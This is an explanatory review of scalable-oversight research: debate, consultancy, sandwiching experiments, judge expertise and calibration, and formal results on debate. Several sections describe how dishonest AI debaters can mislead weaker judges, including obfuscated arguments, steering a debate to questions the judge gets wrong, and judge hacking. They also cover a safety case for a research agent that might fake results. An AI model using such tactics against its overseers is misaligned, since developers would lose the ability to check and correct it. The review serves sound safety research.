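# Scalable oversight when overseers differ widely in expertise

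## What is scalable oversight, and what does it mean for an overseer to be an expert?

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems whose outputs the supervisor cannot reliably check unaided. The supervisor may be a person or a weaker AI model. Most methods give the supervisor help from AI, and most experiments test whether that help leads to better verdicts. Some researchers, including Jain, Bridgers and colleagues in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), prefer the term "amplified oversight" because "scalable" can also mean checking a very large number of outputs.

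Human verdicts matter because developers train models on them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the scores, and the developer then trains the first model to produce outputs that the second one scores highly. The raters are the only check on whether those outputs are true. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains a model merely to sound truthful. The UK's AI Security Institute gives the example of judges who must rate code without being able to tell from reading it how it will run. Its research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, also lists idiosyncratic priors, limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots as sources of error. Random errors tend to average out over many ratings,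 but errors that most raters share do not, and a model can learn to produce whatever triggers them.

People also check AI systems after training. A user decides whether to act on an answer, and an auditor decides whether an action flagged by an automated filter was sabotage or a false alarm. AISI notes that such auditors may often be unfamiliar with the code they review.

### Debate, consultancy, critique and explanation

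Suppose a patient has chest pain and an abnormal electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity). The cause could be a heart attack, which calls for reopening a blocked artery at once, or pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart that usually settles with drugs. The judge who decides between these diagnoses might be a medical student, a general practitioner or a cardiologist. The protocol is the procedure by which AI systems present the case to the judge and the judge reaches a verdict.

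In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. The method assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. For example, the judge might be a student deciding whether an ECG shows a heart attack. The system arguing for a heart attack points to the abnormal segments of the trace. Its opponent replies that they appear in nearly every lead, which a single blocked artery does not usually cause. The student doesn't need to have known this beforehand, only to notice that the first system has no good answer to it.

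In consultancy, one AI system argues for one diagnosis without an opponent, and the judge may question it before deciding. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a baseline for debate and as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which the researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that ordinary chatbot use has the same structure, since a person is deciding whether to accept one model's answer. However, a deployed model may well be right more than half the time.

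A critique is an AI system's description of the flaws in an output. The judge, usually called a reviewer or rater in this setting, might see an AI-written report diagnosing a heart attack, along with a note that the report ignores how the pain eases when the patient sits forward. An explanation is an AI system's account of the reasons for its own answer. It can teach the student what to look for on the trace, but nobody in the protocol is responsible for pointing out what the explanation omits.

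All four end with someone making a judgement. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), current protocols assume that a single human can judge each subtask clearly and correctly, but in hard cases human experts will disagree about some subtasks.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and calibration

A judge with an AI adviser can make two opposite mistakes. Over-reliance, which clinical papers call automation bias, is accepting the advice when it is wrong. Under-reliance is rejecting the advice when it is right. In a hypothetical example, an AI system reads 100 ECGs, choosing between two diagnoses for each, and gets 80 right.

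| Judge | Accepts correct advice | Accepts wrong advice | Final verdict correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical student | 76 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80 of 100 |
| Cardiologist | 64 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80 of 100 |

The student over-relies in 80% of the cases where the advice is wrong and under-relies in 5% of those where it is right. For the cardiologist, both rates are 20%. Both end up with the same accuracy as the AI system alone, but the cardiologist catches 16 of its 20 errors and the student catches four. The cardiologist also rejects 16 correct readings, and in training those rejections would penalise the system for being right.

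Calibration is the match between how confident a judge is and how often the judge is right. If the student claims 90% confidence on each of 100 cases and is right on 80, the student is overconfident by ten percentage points. The cardiologist might claim 90% confidence on 60 cases and be right on 54, then claim 65% on the other 40 and be right on 26. Both are right on 80 cases, but the cardiologist's confidence levels let a hospital identify the 40 patients who need a second opinion.

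Researchers can reward calibration directly. Michael and colleagues ranked their judges by the average of log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to prolong the session. A judge loses about 0.15 points for putting 90% on the right answer and about 3.3 for putting 90% on the wrong one, so a judge who exaggerates confidence scores lower on average. Each extra round lowers the score by 0.05, so it is worthwhile only if the judge expects to learn something from it.

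### Four things called expertise

Calling the cardiologist an expert and the student a novice runs together several differences that need not go together.

The most obvious kind of expertise is domain knowledge, such as knowing what pericarditis looks like on an ECG. A systematic review of 78 studies of ECG reading, summarised in NEJM Clinician, covered more than 10,000 participants and found pooled accuracy of 42% among medical students, 56% among residents, 69% among practising physicians and 75% among cardiologists and cardiology fellows. Real overseers therefore differ by degree in domain knowledge, and even the most expert group misread one ECG in four.

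Expertise is separate from access to information. A student who has seen the patient's blood test may be better placed than a cardiologist who has not, but the cardiologist can catch up in a minute by opening the file. Missing domain knowledge has no comparable fix, so the student can look at the whole ECG and still not know what it means.

General reasoning ability is the capacity to follow a long argument, keep track of its parts and spot contradictions in any field. Experimenters often select people for this ability but not for knowledge. Jain and colleagues, for instance, drew their raters from an online pool filtered for general competency but not for skill at verifying facts.

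Expertise also includes skill at judging arguments, such as knowing what to ask, when to distrust a fluent answer and when to stop. In 33% of the mistakes that Michael and colleagues recorded in their debates, the judge had ended the session too early, either after a single round or straight after switching sides, before the debaters could respond to the new reasoning. It isn't clear that more subject knowledge would have prevented this. AISI notes that non-experts can judge an expert's trustworthiness from surface features such as tone and confidence, and asks whether similar signals exist for AI models. A model trained to persuade judges could presumably learn to fake such signals, which would be a form of judge hacking (winning by exploiting a judge's predictable errors).

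### How experiments create an expertise gap

To test a protocol, researchers need an AI system that knows more or can do more than the judge on the question at hand. They create this expertise gap in three main ways, each of which produces a different kind of non-expert.

The cleanest way to create a gap between judge and expert is to hide a text from the judge. Michael and colleagues used questions about science fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. The debaters, most of them human and standing in for future AI systems, could reveal short verified quotations, at most about 1.8% of an average story per round. Because the stories are fiction, judges could almost never guess the answer from prior knowledge, and in 91% of debates their starting confidence in an answer was between 45% and 55%. But these judges lacked only access to the story, which they could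 have understood perfectly well. The researchers acknowledge that if debates went on indefinitely, debaters could reveal the whole story and close the gap. Verified quotations also give the judge some facts that are certain, which a student comparing two rival interpretations of an ECG does not get.

Recruiting people who do not know the subject comes closer to the medical case. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technical developments unfamiliar to most people, such as mirror life and exascale computing. Before any debate, their human judges picked the true statement 48% of the time, no better than chance. These judges really lacked the relevant knowledge, and they brought their own prior beliefs. However, the researchers describe the questions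 as structurally simple, hard only for someone who lacks the facts, whereas an overseer of advanced AI may have to assess a long chain of reasoning. Because all the judges were non-experts, the study also cannot show how a specialist would have judged the same debates.

Using a weaker AI model as the judge is cheap enough to allow tens of thousands of verdicts. Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue before judges ranging from GPT-5.2 down to small open models, and relied partly on benchmark leaderboards to show that the debater was stronger. They defend this setup because it captures a broad difference in capability, including persuasiveness, whereas hiding a text from the judge captures only one difference. But a general ranking is weak evidence of which model is better on a particular question. Without any induced false beliefs, their AI judges already answered 80% of the questions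 correctly before the debate, which left a rather small gap for debate to close. A weak model also cannot simply replace a human judge, since the human judges in that study gained from debate and the AI judges mostly did not.

### Sandwiching

The design behind most of these experiments comes from Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Cotra's example was GPT-3, then the leading language model. It had been trained on a large amount of text about illness and could perhaps have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it imitated a random internet user. The problem is how people who know less medicine than the model can get its best advice and tell whether they have succeeded.

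Cotra proposed to "sandwich" a model between people who are less capable than it at some task and people who are more capable. The less capable group tries to reproduce the more capable group's judgements, using whatever AI help it can devise. For example, people who cannot code would supervise a coding model, or people who barely know French would supervise a translation model. In the strict form, the experts only score the result at the end. A team supervising a model beyond all human experts would not have such scores to check its work.

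A commenter on Cotra's post objected that the problem is centuries old. For example, a business owner who knows no law must get a good contract from a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants. The commenter doubted that anyone has a good solution in practice.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first test, run at the AI company Anthropic. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a chatbot they knew to be unreliable, which they could question however they liked. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions up to professional level, and QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test on stories of about 5,000 words. A five-minute limit on the QuALITY questions made it impossible to read the whole story. The researchers simplified Cotra's design by using existing answer keys instead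 of experts and by showing participants the right answer after each question, which real overseers would not see.

| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY, 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| Person with model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with model, confidence-weighted vote | 78% | 86% |
| Human experts, published estimates | 90% | 94% |

People who talked with a flawed model through plain conversation did better than either they or the model did alone, though not as well as experts. They developed tactics as they went, such as trusting the model on facts but not on arithmetic, or clearing the conversation and asking about each option afresh. Their confidence also rose, from 54% to 80% on MMLU, where their calibration got worse. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy doubled from 6 points to 12. On the MMLU questions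 where the weighted vote reached its maximum confidence of 99%, the answer was right 81% of the time. Calibration improved on QuALITY, where participants could check quotations against the story.

The study had only ten participants and 100 questions per condition, and the researchers excluded two of the participants. One person in each group of five, working without help, had scored far above the others (84% on MMLU, 89% on QuALITY) and also above the model. Keeping them would have broken the assumption that participants lack something the model can supply. That is a fair reason, but it means the founding experiment removed the wide spread of ability among its overseers.

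### How wide the spread can be

GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that David Rein and colleagues released in November 2023, helps measure the gap between experts and skilled non-experts. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, experts with PhD-level training in the subject answered 65% correctly, while skilled non-experts with web access answered 34% correctly. Guessing among the four options would yield 25%, so web access left the non-experts much closer to chance than to the experts. The experts still missed about a third of the questions, so their answers may be unreliable as an answer key.

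When GPQA was released, it was close to an ideal sandwiching test because GPT-4 scored 39%, according to OpenAI, a little above the non-experts and far below the specialists. Two years later GPT-5.2 scored 92%. On the "Diamond" subset of 198 especially hard questions, for which UK Government BEIS's *GPQA* gives an expert baseline of 69.7%, Artificial Analysis now lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. Vals AI has stopped running *GPQA Diamond* on new models because scores have saturated. Experts no longer outperform the best models on questions like these. A physicist judging a current model's physics is less likely than the model to answer correctly, and a layperson is much less likely to.

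## What do debate's guarantees assume about the human judge?

Part of the case for using debate despite such a gap rests on several theorems showing that a weak judge can reach correct verdicts on problems the judge could never solve alone. But each theorem assumes a specific kind of judge that is not much like a pool of people ranging from students to specialists.

### The PSPACE result

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved the first of these theorems in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They replaced the human judge with a computer program, H, that reads a statement and outputs "true" or "false". H must run in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the statement's length. The debaters have unlimited computing power and always play as well as possible.

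The range of questions H can supervise depends on how many turns the debaters get. With no debaters, H can answer only questions it can solve itself. If one AI system may propose a solution *x*, H can also settle problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as a large sudoku. If an opponent may reply with *y*, the question becomes whether there is some *x* such that, for every possible *y*, H still outputs "true". Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers all of PSPACE.

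PSPACE contains every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. A program can try every line of play one after another and reuse the same memory, but on a large board it would not finish in the lifetime of the universe. According to the theorem, every PSPACE problem has some polynomial-time judge under which optimal debaters produce the right answer. The proof is short because it relies on the textbook result that every PSPACE problem is equivalent to a chain of "there is" and "for every" that ends in a quick check. The debaters supply the moves, and the judge performs the check.

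Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about counting prime numbers. In a small version, two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked how many primes there are up to 16. The answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven, with four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob says the second count is wrong. Alice must then divide those three primes between 9–12 and 13–16, and she says one and two. Bob disputes the count for 13–16. Two more rounds leave Alice committed to the claim that 15 is prime, which the judge can check. For a billion numbers, the debate would take 30 rounds instead of four, and the judge would still test only one number.

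That last small claim is the leaf question, and the debate's outcome depends on the judge getting it right. Suppose the judge believes that 15 is prime. Alice can then say "seven" and win, because her only false claim is that 15 is prime, which the judge believes. She can no longer win with the true answer, since Bob can steer the debate to 15 and the judge will side with him. A single wrong belief is therefore enough for training to reward the wrong total. The theorem avoids this by choosing an H that makes no mistakes, but developers cannot choose human judges who never make mistakes.

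Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy. They infer from it that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' ability limits debate, but they leave open whether people are above that threshold. They note that an amateur can tell who won a professional game of Go by counting the score, and that someone who knows no category theory may still be able to check a single inference about functors. Similarly, a student reading an ECG can measure whether a segment of the trace is raised. But the student needs training to see whether the segment's shape is typical of pericarditis, and debaters may have no way to reduce the second question to the first.

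After running physics debates at OpenAI in 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues wrote in *Writeup* that a human judge must prefer the honest debater more than half the time against every dishonest strategy. A judge who is right in 90% of debates still fails if a single dishonest strategy reliably wins. The team also told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, and therefore to accept any claim on which both debaters agreed. That may be hard for people with firm views of their own. Irving and colleagues had already worried about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion seems true.

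### Errors in unknown places

Later theory includes the human again, as an oracle, a black box that answers any small question in one step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) gives the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Much of the work is mechanical, but someone has to decide whether each study has clear methodological flaws. One AI system writes out the whole review and predicts what a human would say at each such point. The other system picks one step it says is wrong, and the human checks that step. The number of questions a person has to answer stays the same however long the review is.

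Debate proofs usually model the human judge as an oracle with one fixed answer to each question. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) still models human judgement as a function that returns a single bit. If a student and a cardiologist disagree about an ECG, no such function describes them both. Other proofs use a stochastic oracle, which gives each answer with some probability and can therefore represent a judge picked at random from a mixed group. These proofs need a further condition. The guarantee in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) covers K-Lipschitz computations, where a small shift in the oracle's probabilities shifts the probability of the final result by at most K times as much. With K = 10, a change of judges that shifts the oracle's probabilities by five percentage points could shift the probability of the result by 50. Even when the condition holds, debate reproduces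 the group's answers, whether or not they are true.

In 2025 Irving proposed a way to allow for wrong answers. H now stands for the human oracle, which takes a question and returns an answer with some probability. M is a verifier, a procedure that would ask H as many questions as needed to reach the right conclusion. M is too large to run, and debate is a shortcut to its result. The usual assumption is that M is safe when it relies on H. M must therefore handle all of H's faults, repeating questions to average out random errors and asking other questions where H is consistently wrong. Irving instead assumes that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ, which describes how often each question comes up. The assumption doesn't specify which questions H gets wrong.

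The protocol must then work wherever the errors are. Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it, and Irving's "Bob rejection" rule lets Bob choose the errors. He picks a set of questions that make up at most a fraction ε of μ, and may overwrite the human's answer to any of them that comes up in the debate. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if some argument for the claim survives an ε-fraction of errors.

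Suppose there are 1,000 equally common leaf questions, and novices get 100 wrong while experts get 10 wrong. Then ε is 0.1 for novices and 0.01 for experts, so Bob may overwrite 100 answers with novice judges and 10 with experts. Suppose also that 60 of the questions support Alice's claim and any 30 of them would establish it. Alice wins with experts, because at least 50 supporting answers remain, but loses with novices. Better judges therefore let an honest debater establish more. However, the rule is safe but useless when Alice loses with either group. This happens if her claim depends on a chain of 20 answers that must all be right, or if only eight of the 1,000 questions bear on it, since Bob can overwrite all eight.

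A more serious difficulty is that μ may be the wrong distribution. Novices are right on 90% of questions drawn evenly from the 1,000 and experts on 99%, but trained debaters choose which questions reach the human. A dishonest debater that can steer to any leaf question needs only one that the judge gets wrong, and even experts get ten wrong. The judge may then see only those questions, in which case an expert with a 1% average error rate will be wrong every time.

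Expertise matters again if the dishonest debater can steer the debate to only some of the leaf questions. Suppose the structure of the argument limits the debater to 20 of them, in effect chosen at random. The chance that the judge would get at least one of those 20 wrong is about 88% for novices and 18% for experts.

Irving and colleagues' 2018 experiment contains a small example of steering. The judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% with random pixels to 88.9% when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them. However, the classifier's errors on random pixels were fairly scattered, while the successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9.

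A developer can at least observe which questions trained debaters put to the judge. Estimating ε on those questions requires better answers for comparison, perhaps from a team of specialists with more time, and the estimate may become outdated as the debaters keep training. Irving also sketched a way to enforce the limit on Bob. At the start of the debate, the developer freezes a copy of Bob, which Irving calls Cliff. Cliff decides which answers Bob may overwrite, and its memory is reset after each question. The developer tests Cliff on random questions from μ to make sure it does not reject too many. Cliff would need to have worked out a great deal in advance, which may not be feasible.

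### When more judges make things worse

Adding judges averages out random errors but not systematic errors, which most judges of the same kind share. For example, if most students believe that raised ST segments on an ECG always mean a heart attack, adding more students won't correct the error.

Irving and colleagues suggested that a majority vote of randomly chosen judges might be better than a single judge. That depends on who is in the pool. Suppose that on one yes-or-no question, novices are right 40% of the time and experts 95%. If *n* is the share of novices, a randomly drawn judge is right with probability 0.40*n* + 0.95(1 − *n*), or 0.95 − 0.55*n*. This is above one half only if *n* is below 0.45/0.55, or about 82%. The table gives the chance that the majority is right if judges are drawn independently.

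| Share of novices in the pool | 1 judge | 11 judges | 101 judges | 1,001 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 56.5% | 67% | 91% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 45.5% | 38% | 18% | 0.2% |

With 70% novices, a large enough vote will almost certainly reach the right verdict. With 90%, adding judges makes the wrong verdict more likely, and repeated votes would nearly all agree, which would look like reliability. Even below the threshold, a mixed pool needs many more judges than a pool of experts. A majority of three experts is right 99% of the time, whereas a pool with 70% novices needs about 315 judges to do as well. Giving experts more weight could help if someone can identify them.

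The 82% threshold applies only to this question. On a question that novices get right 60% of the time, no share of novices would turn the majority against the truth. A developer who checks that the pool's majority is usually right is therefore again checking an average across questions, and a debater can look for the questions that the majority gets wrong.

### Obfuscated arguments

Debate can fail even with a perfect judge of leaf questions if the honest debater can't find the opponent's mistake. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), reported this problem in further physics debates. Their judges answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly but missed at least one easy physics problem, so they could reason well but lacked subject knowledge. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a false answer in which only a few steps were wrong. Both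 debaters knew the argument failed somewhere, but neither knew where. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number built to be extremely hard to factor. An honest debater says that it has prime factors other than itself and supports this with a standard test. The dishonest debater says that it has no such factors below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor RSA-2048 to know which. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would fool a judge, because the two arguments look so different. In physics, they found the dishonest arguments much harder to distinguish from honest ones.

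The general strategy is to defend a false answer with a relevant subclaim that has about a 50% chance of being true, then defend that subclaim the same way. In the formal version, each claim splits into two, and exactly one claim at the bottom is false. After ten splits there are 1,024 claims at the bottom, so a debater who picks one at random will almost certainly pick a true one. The judge then sees a sound step and a debater who insists that there is a mistake somewhere else, which is also what the judge would see if a dishonest critic were attacking an honest argument.

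The expertise gap makes this worse. Barnes and Christiano observe that experts can often justify 90% confidence in an answer without being able to write down, in reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check. An expert's concepts shorten the argument, but the expert may trust them from experience rather than proof. Two cardiologists could stop at the claim that a trace shows pericarditis. If a student needs 64 smaller claims to reach the same point, a dishonest debater has 64 places to hide a mistake instead of one. The leaf questions also require finer judgments. In one of Barnes and Christiano's physics arguments, the debaters' largest disagreement at the bottom was between probabilities of roughly 100% and 96%. Judges often needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

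They concluded that debate can be trusted only if random checks would find a flaw in the argument or if the argument would still hold despite several flaws. An argument short enough for the debaters to write out in full meets the first condition, but limiting debate to such arguments removes much of its advantage.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) mitigates the problem by no longer requiring Bob to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, states an answer and divides the argument for it into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice then picks one subclaim to divide further, and must say whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. At each level, the protocol compares Bob's earlier estimate for a claim with the probability implied by his new estimates for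 its subclaims. Alice earns points for a discrepancy only if she predicted its direction. The final round compares Bob's estimate with a human judgement.

Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob can give each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If Alice does the same at the next level, he is off by about one point. Alice therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw neither side can find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice without needing much more computing power than she has. The proof requires a small, fixed number of subclaims per round, because the computing power Bob needs grows exponentially with that number.

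A new risk for an honest Alice is that Bob can assign slightly low probabilities to many true subclaims. Alice can overcome this only with a stable argument. In a stable argument, if each subclaim has at most a probability δ of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρδ, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an earlier definition that had undermined the main theorem. For example, suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. The majority disappears only if a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, so ρ = 4. A proof with ten indispensable steps has ρ = 10. The number of debates needed before training gives a useful signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of levels, so three levels take about 64 debates for the drug claim and about 1,000 for the proof.

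The protocol needs stable arguments to be useful, but not to be safe. If Alice can offer only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them even if they are correct. This could exclude much of mathematics, where one wrong step invalidates a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handling such claims separately with machine-checked proofs.

None of this corrects the human judge's errors. The last round treats the human's answer as the truth, so a novice who gets the leaf question wrong penalises Bob for an accurate estimate. Stability limits how far scattered errors can spread. With ρ = 4 at each of three levels, a 0.1% chance of error at each leaf can grow to at most 6.4% at the top. A 1% chance, the experts' average in the earlier example, can grow to up to 64%. At the novices' 10%, the bound exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic errors in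 human input among the problems still to solve.

### How few judgements a debate needs

If every leaf judgement has to be very accurate, the number of judgements a debate requires matters. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define Debate Query Complexity as the smallest number of bits a verifier must read, across the question and the debate transcript, to be certain of the right verdict. They prove that for the problems debate can efficiently decide (PSPACE/poly, a slight extension of PSPACE), this number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. For an input of a million bits, it is around 20.

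In this form of cross-examination, Alice writes out every step of a computation, and Bob either accepts it or identifies one step he says is faulty. If the computation is a circuit with a million logic gates, the verifier reads about 20 bits to learn which gate Bob means and three more, the gate's output and its two inputs, to check whether he is right. Letting the verifier choose at random what to read would not reduce the reading much, because any problem that depends on all *n* bits of its input still requires at least log₂ *n* − 3 queries.

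This is encouraging for a developer with few specialists. In an example from the prover-estimator paper, two debaters argue over a large software change until they disagree only about which version of a library is in use, and the judge checks that one fact. If each debate ended in a single question that took a specialist five minutes to answer, one specialist could settle 10,000 debates in about 830 hours, or 21 working weeks. The developer would not need novices, and the 82% threshold would no longer matter. Training might require many more debates, but Irving and colleagues proposed training a model to predict the human verdicts, so that people would judge only a sample.

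The theorem proves slightly less than this. Its 20 queries are bits of text, most of which only identify a location, and it assumes a verifier that follows fixed rules. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many queries debate would need if some went to a human oracle, or if the debaters had limited computing power. The caffeine example suggests that very few human judgements may be needed, but there the debater has to write out the whole argument in steps that a human can judge. Experts would also still get some leaf questions wrong. Using only experts cuts the dishonest debater's targets from 100 in 1,000 questions to ten, which helps only if it is difficult to steer the debate towards those ten.

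### What a safety case asks of judges

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. The one in this paper concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The developer trains the agent through debate and keeps training it after deployment.

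In the sketch, H is human judgement, which may be "an average or sample of multiple human judges". A second model, S, simulates H and decides most debates. Buhl and colleagues assume that random errors cancel out over training, so what remains to be proved is that H has little systematic error relative to reality and that S has little relative to H. For the first, they suggest trial debates and tests in subjects such as mathematics, where the answers are known. They acknowledge that good results there may not carry over to other subjects, that judges may have unnoticed biases, and that nobody knows how low the error needs to be.

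When H is a mixed pool, one requirement can be met without the other. On the question that novices get right 40% of the time, a simulation of a pool with 90% novices would learn to predict the wrong verdict. The simulation would be accurate, and more human data would make it more accurate. Random errors do average out here, but the novices' mistake remains, and a debater could learn to exploit it (judge hacking).

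Buhl and colleagues limit the damage in other ways. They restrict the agent to technical questions without value judgements, where they expect people to be less biased. They also require a setting in which a few mistakes cannot cause a disaster. Because they can't tell where the judges will fail, they assume every remaining mistake does as much harm as possible. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure. The possible improvements they list include better tools for judges, rules that let debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased, and finding "the right number and type of judges".

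## How well do people judge AI debates on subjects they do not know?

The theorems do not show how often real people reach the right verdict. Researchers have measured this mostly with QuALITY, the reading-comprehension test that Bowman and colleagues used for sandwiching, because its hardest questions are difficult to answer without reading the story. The earliest experiments found that debate did not help judges, but later ones found that it helped a great deal. The reason for the change matters because an overseer of advanced AI will usually lack far more knowledge than the contents of a short story.

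### Short debates that did not help

Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran the first two of these experiments in 2022. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, people who knew a passage well wrote one argument for the correct answer and another for a wrong one. Judges who had not read the whole passage then chose between the answers, and were no more accurate with the arguments than without them. Their accuracy did improve when they were given short extracts that a person had picked from the passage.

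One possible explanation was that each side had given only one argument, with no response to the other. *Two-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* therefore tested an added round of counterarguments, but accuracy still did not improve. The researchers remained optimistic about debate in general, but not on this task.

### Human debaters and a hidden story

Michael and colleagues obtained a positive result from the same dataset in 2023. Their 19 participants served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal reasoning.

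Only the debaters could read the story. They wrote their opening statements at the same time and then replied in turn. The judge could comment after each round and decided when to stop. In consultancy, the single consultant could write and quote twice as much per round as a debater, so that the judge could see the same amount of material in both protocols. The team also ran both protocols with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters, but people judged all 413 sessions.

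| Protocol | Sessions | Correct verdicts | Average rounds | New quotation per round | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 characters | 0.11 |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 characters | 0.17 |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 characters | 0.16 |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 characters | 0.17 |

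With human experts, judges were right ten percentage points more often in debate than in consultancy. If the two protocols were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. This is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence, particularly because the calculation treats the sessions as independent although many shared a story. The mix of participants also differed between the two protocols, because the researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 but developed consultancy only in June.

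Debate came fairly close to the best possible result on these questions. Some QuALITY questions are ambiguous or have a doubtful official answer, and the debaters, who had read the stories, rated how often this happened. The researchers used these ratings to estimate that even a perfect reader would match the official answer only about 92.5% of the time.

The advantage of debate seems to come from an opponent who can reveal what the other side leaves out. Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get a decisive piece of evidence from the consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote the missing passage. Debates were also shorter, at 68% of the length of consultancies. Under the study's scoring rule, human debate was the only protocol in which the average judge did better than someone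 who declared 50–50 odds and stopped immediately.

Judges' confidence differed from their accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points in human debates and 17 in human consultancies, as the calibration errors in the table show. Debate judges were still overconfident when they felt surest, and were right 88% of the time when they put at least 95% on an answer. Below 90% confidence they tended to be underconfident, while judges of human consultants were overconfident in that range too.

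The judges also varied widely in accuracy. The best two got all 36 of their human debates right, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. If the two halves judged similar numbers of debates, the bottom half averaged 78% at most. The judges had much the same access to information, and many had trained in competitive debate, so differences in subject knowledge cannot easily explain the gap. Carelessness may explain part of it. In 38% of the debates that were judged wrongly, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 29% the dishonest debater appealed to a false intuition the judge held.

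With GPT-4 as the expert, debate had no advantage. One reason is that GPT-4 was bad at finding evidence. It quoted about a third as much new text per round as human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates had already been quoted. It was also bad at lying, and an opponent adds little if the judge can already catch most lies alone. When a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, judges were right 87% of the time, compared with 74% when it defended the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges can spot a clumsy lie but can never quite rule out that an honest consultant is hiding something.

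### AI debaters and human judges

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) got a different result with better AI debaters. GPT-4 Turbo debated questions about QuALITY's science fiction stories. For each turn it wrote 16 candidate arguments, and another copy of the model, which could not see the story, chose the one it rated most persuasive. Each debate lasted three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument, and software marked quotations as verified if they matched the story word for word.

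The researchers recruited 30 judges through an annotation company and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts. They did not select judges for accuracy, because a developer overseeing a model on questions nobody can answer could not do so either. The judges then practised for five weeks. In the final test, they gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions without learning which verdicts were right.

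Judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. On a separate set of 24 questions, people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, so debate improved accuracy by roughly 28 percentage points. As in the earlier study, most of the mistakes in consultancy came from dishonest consultants. Accuracy also varied less between judges in debate than in consultancy, because dishonest consultants fooled some judges much more easily than others. This is encouraging for a mixed group of overseers, although these 21 judges had all passed the same selection and had the same practice.

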